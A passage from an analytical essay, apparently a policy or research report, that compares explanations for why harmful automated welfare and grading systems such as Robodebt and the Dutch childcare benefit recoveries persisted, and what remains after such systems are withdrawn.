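Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people, and that systems other work depended on were harder to remove. Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries fit both patterns, but the researchers derived the patterns from the same 40 cases and did not test them on new ones. They also found that most owners left past decisions unchanged after abandoning a system. England and Michigan were exceptions, and both reversed large numbers of decisions.

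Their description of SyRI is partly wrong. They write that it falsely identified thousands of low-income residents as fraudsters and that the government paid €30,000 to the families, but those details appear to come from the childcare benefits scandal. The mistake makes it seem that SyRI ended after mass false accusations, when it ended on privacy grounds.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, examined 43 disputes over AI systems. It found that campaigns benefited when people could clearly attribute harm to a system, and when a workable alternative existed. The exam case had both. Pi and colleagues also stress that victories are often partial or reversible, which fits the Michigan case. However, many of their candidate cases came from the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

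### Why exposed cases are a biased sample

Researchers can study a harmful system only if someone has exposed it. If an official notices a fault during testing and quietly fixes it, there may be no scandal to record. A system may also do harm for years without outsiders learning that it exists. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it from a published report. Johnson and colleagues also searched in English and selected well-documented cases, which favours prominent American disputes.

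Court records have a similar problem. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the resolved cases, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this probably reflects which cases reach court and does not prove that access causes success. Lawyers may take only strong cases, which may also be those where evidence is easiest to get. The figures also exclude people who paid a demand because they assumed the government was right.

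The three systems in this comparison also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The exam grades differed from Robodebt in timing, publicity, political weight, money and whether a substitute was available, and any combination of these could explain the four-day reversal. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the four parts of the United Kingdom, which used different models to award grades in the same summer. Since all four dropped their models, the details of the model seem to have mattered less than the circumstances, but it is unclear from this comparison what would have kept a model in use.

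## What kept the systems running: the explanations compared

A good explanation of persistence should show why people with the power to stop a system continued it after they had evidence against it, and why it ended when it did. Income averaging explains why Robodebt produced false debts, but not why DHS kept using it when it could have stopped at any time. Exposed scandals are also a biased sample of harmful systems, so even a close fit with the known cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

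### Opacity

Jenna Burrell, who studies computing and society, argued in 2016 that an algorithm can be opaque for three reasons. Its owner may keep it secret, most people may lack the skill to read the code, or, in machine learning, even specialists may find it hard to follow how the model works. If technical difficulty kept a system running, critics would struggle to say what was wrong with it, and the system would be at risk of being shut down once somebody worked it out.

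Robodebt does not fit this pattern. According to Dunlop's *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*, recipients who gave interviews in December 2016 and January 2017 had already identified averaging and the reversed burden of proof. The scheme then ran for almost three more years. The Dutch risk classification model was much harder to understand, but people could see that a parent had lost a year's benefit over a missing signature without understanding the model. England's exam algorithm was more complicated than averaging, but it lasted only four days.

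Uninformative letters and web pages did affect individuals. The public administration scholar Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes a web page where clicking "Next" meant admitting the overpayment, which people could learn only by reading to the end. This probably led more people to pay. But DHS updated its notices between April 2017 and October 2018 so that they disclosed the use of averaging, according to *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making*, a teaching case about Robodebt by Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2023). Robodebt continued for a year after the last update, so recipients' ignorance of the method cannot be what kept it running.

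Hidden rulings and legal advice better explain why the systems kept running. The Australian tribunal's first-tier decisions were private, so one recipient's win could not help others. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people challenge algorithmic decisions, uses Robodebt to show that a right of appeal can correct individual decisions while leaving the system in place. The timing also supports this explanation, because the government backed down when a public ruling was close.

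The legal doubts about Robodebt were never entirely secret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that in 2017 a Senate committee called for the scheme's immediate suspension and questioned whether DHS could legally make people disprove a debt. But parliament had no proof that the government's own lawyers shared these doubts. In the Netherlands, the most important rulings were public and supported the tax authority, so hidden rulings explain little about why the Dutch system kept running.

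### Diffuse responsibility

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was concerned with blame after the event, but the same division of work can also stop officials from correcting a mistake, because each can reasonably believe that it is somebody else's problem.

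If divided responsibility delays corrections, warnings should stall where work passes from one organisation or post to another. This happened in all three long-running cases. DSS knew the law on averaging, but DHS ran the scheme. The Dutch tax authority wanted a change in the law, but the Ministry of Social Affairs refused to make it. At DEWR, the policy team and the lawyers each assumed that the other had checked the automatic cancellations. The DEWR case is the clearest evidence because nobody there appears to have been hiding anything when the fault arose.

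Thompson's problem of many hands explains less when one person had all the necessary knowledge. Mark Withnell understood both the plan and DSS's objection to it. Malisa Golightly had the authority to seek outside legal advice and knew that no existing advice covered the whole scheme.

Division also weakens outside checks if they rely on one another. Suppose four bodies could each stop a scheme, and each has a 70% chance of noticing a fault. If they investigate independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%. If three of them accept whatever the first one reports, that chance rises to 30%.

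Australia's checks were closer to the second situation. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information, and DHS lawyers then cited his report to their own Secretary. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that Robodebt involved "a complete breakdown of all the accountability checks and balances". In the Netherlands, the tax authority and the highest administrative court each treated the other's reading of the law as support for its own.

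Bouwmeester draws on a distinction between courts as "problem-solvers", which put right one person's case, and "system-fixers", which look for faults in how an agency makes decisions. This helps explain how a check can correct individual cases without stopping a harmful system. The Australian tribunal solved problems for the few people who appealed, but nobody made sure that its decisions changed the scheme.

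Warnings from several bodies don't guarantee a response either. The Dutch inquiry of 2024 found that the Council of State, the association of municipalities and the National Ombudsman had all pointed out problems with the benefits law, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The government did not fundamentally change the law. It had enough information by then, but nobody was required to act on it.

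### Administrative routine and path dependence

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers had moved discretion over how to apply the law from caseworkers to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who designed the systems. In their examples, student grants and traffic fines, officials at first judged each case themselves, then entered details on a screen, and finally left almost every decision to software.

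This is risky because the people who can change the rule seldom meet anyone it harms, and the staff who do meet them cannot change it. Australia's job-seeker penalties fit this explanation well, because the software cancelled a benefit before an official could consider whether that was appropriate, and for over a year officials did not object. In Robodebt, however, some feedback did reach the agency's leaders. Moynihan writes that compliance officers raised problems verbally and in writing in early 2016, and that the leaders dismissed them. Routine therefore explains how averaging came to seem normal better than it explains why it was defended after January 2017.

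The Dutch recoveries were largely a manual routine in which officials examined the papers and set the benefit to zero. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) uses the scandal to study what happens when an agency joins a wider data-sharing network. Earlier research had treated burdensome procedures as a way for governments to discourage people from claiming benefits. In such a network, exclusion can also spread because one office acts on another's information without reconsidering it. Similarly, the "intent or gross negligence" label could also shut parents out of debt counselling.

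Path dependence is a stronger claim than routine. As the political scientist Paul Pierson used the term in 2000, early steps matter because of increasing returns, where each step along a path makes staying on it more attractive compared with leaving it. Increasing returns typically come from high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, and the advantage of doing what everyone else does.

Robodebt had set-up costs. The 2015 budget gave DHS A$204.9 million over five years to detect and deter fraud and non-compliance, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*. But averaging did not become more accurate with practice, and DHS could keep its website and data-matching without averaging. As the scheme grew, so did the amount that the government would have to refund. This might discourage ministers from admitting a mistake, but it raised the cost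 of ending the scheme without a matching rise in the benefit of continuing it.

Dutch case law is a better example of increasing returns. Every ruling for the tax authority made it easier to predict the next one and harder to justify ruling differently, especially since the judges valued consistency.

Jacob Priergaard's research, summarised in the Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, found that Australian governments had introduced new welfare compliance measures almost every year for 30 years. Each year's budget required agencies to find savings. This pattern could reflect path dependence, or it could be the effect of the same budget pressure recurring each year. If the budget rules caused the pattern, changing them should end it, whereas a path-dependent system would continue without them. Priergaard's proposal to reform the budget process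 fits the budget-pressure explanation.

### Deliberate concealment and deliberate ignorance

Concealment requires somebody who knows about a fault and hides it from people who might act on it. If documents go missing through ordinary disorder, helpful ones should be lost as often as embarrassing ones, so losing mainly embarrassing ones suggests concealment. Most of the material known to be missing in Robodebt was embarrassing. References to averaging disappeared from the proposal to Cabinet, the 2014 legal advice was missing from a reply to the Ombudsman, and the lawyers' appendix was missing from the Ombudsman's own report. But inquiries look for embarrassing documents, so they would notice the loss of those more often than the loss of helpful ones.

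When Justice Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he recalled the saying that, between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff-up" (quoted in Smith's *Rage against the machine*). The Royal Commission, which later had the internal emails, described "venality, incompetence and cowardice" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The NACC then found that two of the six people referred to it had intentionally misled others. There was therefore concealment at two important moments, but the evidence does not support a single plot lasting from 2015 to 2019.

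Hannah and Botterill (2025), in *Ignoring harm, saving face*, offer an explanation between the two. Using evidence given to the Royal Commission, they argue that a wide range of officials in both departments knew or had direct evidence that the scheme was unlawful and inaccurate, while senior executives worked hard to avoid acknowledging this or having it written down. The executives cast doubt on legal advice, promoted misleading accounts inside their departments and sidelined people who raised concerns. Van Krieken's *The Organization of Ignorance* (2024) similarly describes "systemic, wilful ignorance", but treats it partly as a normal feature of organisations.

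Deliberate ignorance could explain why DHS never put certain questions to lawyers. Jason Ryman told a colleague to hold back a direct question about averaging in January 2015, and two years later Golightly did not want to "scare the horses". But the explanation is hard to disprove, because a missing record could reflect a wish not to know, haste, overwork or, as Ryman explained his own decision, confidence that the answer was obvious. The strongest evidence for deliberate ignorance therefore comes from cases where an official had a specific reason for doubt, could have resolved it and had no good reason not to.

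Dutch officials misinformed the data protection regulator, left Palmen's memo out of briefings and sent parliament an incomplete copy of it. The 2020 committee mostly could not establish why, so concealment has less support as an explanation in the Dutch case.

### Savings, suspicion and commitment

A government that has already budgeted for a scheme's savings must find the money elsewhere if it stops the scheme. Robodebt fits this explanation closely. Priergaard points out that an agency responsible only for delivering services can save money only through greater efficiency or stricter compliance. DHS could not meet its target by redesigning benefits, because DSS was responsible for policy. Moynihan adds that the government judged Robodebt by gross savings, which officials treated as targets, so a false debt counted as a success once someone had paid it.

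But money was not always enough to keep a system running, since both Australia and Michigan gave up methods that were bringing it in. In the Netherlands, the strict reading of the law was older than the agreement on €25 million for extra checks, so the money can explain some of the pressure on staff but not where the strict reading came from.

Suspicion of claimants changes how officials interpret complaints. An official who expects fraud may hear an explanation as an excuse. Moynihan reports that Alan Tudge, while responsible for DHS, warned benefit recipients on television: "We will find you, we will track you down". In the Netherlands, *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces a growing focus on fraud back to the 1990s. This focus led to a law with heavy sanctions even for administrative errors. The 2024 Dutch inquiry also blamed the furore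 over the Bulgarian fraud for a more aggressive attitude towards non-Dutch citizens, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

Suspicion of claimants helps explain why Eric Wiebes accepted his officials' hostile account of parents in 2016, even though he had earlier asked why they had to repay everything. Suspicion can also lead to practices that seem to confirm it. Robodebt treated silence as agreement with the debt, so people who missed its letters because they had moved house added to the apparent number of overpayments.

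In 1976, the American psychologist Barry Staw tested another reason for persistence. He asked 240 business students to play an executive who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen which division to fund first, and then learned that the choice had gone badly, gave that division about US$13 million of the next US$20 million. The other groups gave the division funded first about US$8 million to US$9.5 million. Staw concluded that people may invest more in a failing decision to justify having made it. Researchers now call this escalation of commitment.

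If this happened at DHS, people who had helped launch Robodebt should have defended it more firmly than newcomers. They largely did. Karen Harfield, Barry Jackson, Mark Gladman and Renee Leon all raised questions about the scheme, and all were new to their posts or standing in for absent colleagues. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen was also new when she examined CAF 11.

But routine would produce the same pattern, because newcomers have had less time to get used to a practice. And new leaders did not end either system quickly. Robodebt continued for two years under Leon, and successive Dutch state secretaries left all-or-nothing recovery in place. England's exam regulator publicly committed itself to its algorithm the day before the results came out, then abandoned it within days.

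### The Rinta-Kahila study of Robodebt

The best-known attempt to combine such causes is by Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*. It is a case study of how Robodebt began, why it continued and how it lost legitimacy. The researchers use systems thinking, an approach that looks at how the parts of an organisation affect one another over time, together with the idea that every organisation works within limits. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, a summary of the research, describes three kinds:

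- **Technical limits:** the design of a system restricts what it can do. Robodebt's software could not reconstruct fortnightly earnings from annual records.
- **Managerial limits:** policies restrict what staff may do. DHS told employees to send people to the website instead of examining their cases.
- **Cultural and political limits:** shared assumptions restrict what leaders are willing to consider. Leaders who saw welfare fraud as a major problem concentrated on financial targets.

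In this model, the limits reinforce one another. Political leaders developed a form of tunnel vision because they wanted to balance the budget and saw claimants as likely fraudsters. DHS then planned the system with little outside advice. The government's digital agency said it had been "locked out", and the only risk recorded in a risk plan was insufficient resources. The software produced false debts, and the new procedures removed the staff checks that might have caught them. Distressed recipients overloaded the call centres, which left the remaining staff less able to help.

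Economic and political incentives then kept leaders from changing course. Robodebt lost legitimacy only as campaigners, tribunal members and finally the courts challenged its legal basis.

The 2022 study was published before the Royal Commission obtained the internal emails. The same researchers' teaching case relies on public sources, including Ombudsman reports, the Senate inquiry, news coverage, and submissions from the staff union and the #NotMyDebt campaign. These sources are good evidence of what recipients and frontline staff experienced, but they contain much less about what senior officials knew.

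Later evidence contradicts the teaching case's statement that nobody had tested whether the system might overcalculate debts. DHS had found in 2014 that averaging inflated debts overall, but went ahead anyway. The University of Queensland attributes the failure to leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to examine the scheme critically. Inability and unwillingness are different explanations, since better information could help leaders who cannot see a fault but would do little to change the minds of those who have decided not to look.

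The model is useful mainly because it connects causes that other accounts treat separately, but its main weakness is that it is based only on Robodebt. Many government programmes have budget targets, limited software and leaders with strong assumptions, and a study of one case cannot show why most of these programmes do not end in disaster.

### The explanations against the cases

The table rates each explanation of why the systems lasted. "Strong" means the evidence connects the cause to a particular decision to continue a system. "Partial" means the cause explains only some of the delay in ending a system, or the evidence is indirect or mixed. "Contrary" means a system lasted without the cause or ended quickly despite it.

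| Explanation | Robodebt | Dutch recoveries | Targeted Compliance Framework | Exam grades and MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical obscurity | Contrary: critics understood averaging by early 2017 | Contrary: the effect of the strict rule was easy to see | Partial: staff took years to trace the effects of software errors | Contrary: a complex exam model lasted four days |
| Hidden rulings and advice | Strong | Partial: the main rulings were public | Contrary: the first pause came before outsiders knew | Little evidence |
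| Diffuse responsibility | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial: ministers and a regulator shared the exam decision, yet acted fast |
| Administrative routine | Partial: explains the start better than the delay | Strong | Strong | Partial: the exam model was too new to be routine |
| Increasing returns | Contrary: the refund bill grew with the scheme | Partial: each ruling supported the next | Little evidence | Little evidence |
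| Deliberate concealment | Strong, for events in 2015 and 2017 | Partial: motives mostly unproven | Contrary: DEWR sought outside legal advice | Little evidence |
| Budget savings | Strong | Partial: the strict reading came first | Little evidence | Partial: MiDAS raised money but changed anyway |
| Suspicion of claimants | Partial | Strong | Little evidence | Partial: pupils were not suspects, but Michigan's claimants were |
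| Escalation of commitment | Partial: newcomers asked more questions | Partial: successors also continued | Little evidence | Contrary: Ofqual reversed its position within days |

Diffuse responsibility has the broadest support, but it is so common in government that it may be present in many systems that officials repair without scandal. It seems to matter most in combination with other factors.

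Concealment is the clearest example, because an organisation is easier to mislead when it depends on others for its information. If a single office had written the law, run the computers and answered the appeals, an official hiding averaging from it would have had to deceive many colleagues who could see the facts for themselves. Withnell needed to mislead only a few people at DSS, because DSS relied on DHS to describe DHS's own plan. Two years later, the Ombudsman relied on DSS to explain why DSS had dropped its objections.

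The pressure to save money and the division of responsibility also made each other worse. DHS had to deliver the savings, but DSS had much of the expertise on whether the plan was lawful. Similarly, the Dutch tax authority had a savings target, while another ministry controlled the childcare rules.

Even deliberate deception may grow out of ordinary working conditions. In The Westminster Tradition podcast episode *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC*, Kilgour discussed four factors that contributed to the corrupt conduct in Robodebt: ignorance of the law, failure to work with lawyers, rushed timelines and pressure from senior people. None of these requires an intention to deceive, but together they make a misleading answer more tempting and less likely to be challenged.

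### How institutions resist challenges

Pi and colleagues study persistence by looking at how institutions respond when people object to an algorithm. From 87 candidate disputes, they kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The three disagreed on 12 cases, mainly because the reviewers had found additional sources, and settled these by discussion.

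The study identified six ways in which institutions respond. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal contain examples of all of them:

- **Denying responsibility:** Dutch ministers told parents to pursue childcare agencies themselves.
- **Denying or playing down harm:** Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that the tax authority had caused parents unnecessary harm.
- **Restricting challenges:** the Australian government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt, which removed the dispute from her case.
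- **Justifying the algorithm:** Tudge insisted in January 2017 that "the system is working".
- **Avoiding scrutiny:** the Dutch government withheld internal documents from MPs.
- **Conceding a little or delaying:** DHS improved its letters and website but kept averaging.

Pi and colleagues also found that one advantage cannot simply replace another. A large campaign may achieve little if no authority can enforce a change, and clear proof of harm may not be enough if the institution has no workable alternative. The most important factor can also change during a dispute, from evidence of who caused the harm early on to enforcement after a victory.

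The longest example is a 14-year dispute in Idaho over a formula for disabled people's care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state called the formula a trade secret. The claimants then argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new system. The state had still not fully complied by 2026. Robodebt's opponents also did better by attacking the legal basis of the debts than by asking the Department of Human Services to improve the process.

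The study uses public sources, so it can describe a response more reliably than the reason for it. Internal records show that DSS's misleading reply to the Ombudsman in March 2017 came from a mixture of deliberate deception, honest confusion and poor record-keeping, but from outside it would look like one institution avoiding scrutiny.

### What automation added

Harmful enforcement can last for years without an algorithm. Bouwmeester points to Norway, where from at least 2012 to 2019 the welfare agency applied national rules that conflicted with European law. It demanded at least 2,400 unjustified repayments, and 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud. In Ireland, public authorities unlawfully charged elderly people for residential care for nearly three decades, despite growing doubts that the charges were legal. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel took a similar view of Australia: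 "The problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology" (quoted by Graycar and Masters).

That is right about the origin of the harm, but automation increased its scale and speed. At the old rate of about 20,000 reviews a year, a ten-week delay in seeking legal advice would have affected about 3,800 people. At 20,000 notifications a week, the same delay could have affected 200,000. Each week of delay therefore did much more harm, even if automation did not make officials slower to respond.

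Automation also reduced the number of staff who saw a whole case. A compliance officer who phoned an employer might have discovered that someone had worked for only half the year. Under Robodebt, employees could not always explain how the system had calculated a debt. One customer service officer told the union that they had first heard of the scheme from television and customers' complaints. Dutch reviewers also lacked information, because they did not know why the risk model had selected a case.

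The reversed burden of proof may have mattered most. Shirley Gregor, one of the researchers in the Rinta-Kahila study, told ANU that the reversal is especially difficult for people who cannot easily obtain the relevant records. DHS could have reversed the burden without automation, and Dutch parents had to prove their claims to human officials. But requesting payslips takes staff time, so a department that keeps the burden of proof can raise only as many debts as it can investigate. DHS removed that limit by transferring the work to recipients.

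Gregor also cited a counterexample, a child protection system in New Zealand that gave better results with an algorithm than without one and allowed staff to override individual decisions. But the power to override is useful only if staff have the time and information to use it and the software lets them, which Australia's job-seeker system did not.

### What outlasts a withdrawn system

Turning off a system may leave its effects in place. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls these remains "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds:

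- **Legitimacy:** people continue to distrust the institution.
- **Accountability:** nobody settles who was responsible.
- **Capability:** staff have lost skills that the software replaced.
- **Data:** false classifications remain in official records.
- **Procedure:** employees keep following steps designed around the system.
- **Equity:** disadvantaged people continue to suffer from earlier decisions.

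According to Frimpong, these effects last because organisations remember old categories, reuse contaminated data, adapt their work to the software and avoid admitting fault. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, which would require an organisation to preserve records of past decisions, review what went wrong, repair the harm and name someone responsible for the work. An outside body would have to enforce the checklist, since an organisation that wants to avoid blame has little reason to follow it voluntarily.

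The paper develops a concept but does not test it. One of its two examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it favoured men. Frimpong concedes that no independent evidence shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. The other example, the Dutch scandal, is far better documented. Frimpong cites the long delays in compensation and more than 1,600 cases in which youth protection services removed children from affected families.

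But the paper treats the Dutch scandal mainly as the result of the risk model. Much of the lasting damage came from all-or-nothing recovery, and deleting or repairing an algorithm would not have prevented it. Frimpong and Pi et al. both write that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor, but the model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

The categories are still useful if they include damage from ordinary rules and records. The Dutch watchlist, for example, kept sending people's later applications for manual checks, regardless of why they had been listed. In Australia, the accountability problem continued after the Royal Commission. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* found that, in the months after the inquiry, public service leaders rarely discussed what had gone wrong. Staff who do not hear their leaders discuss a failure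 have less reason to believe that the next warning will be welcome.
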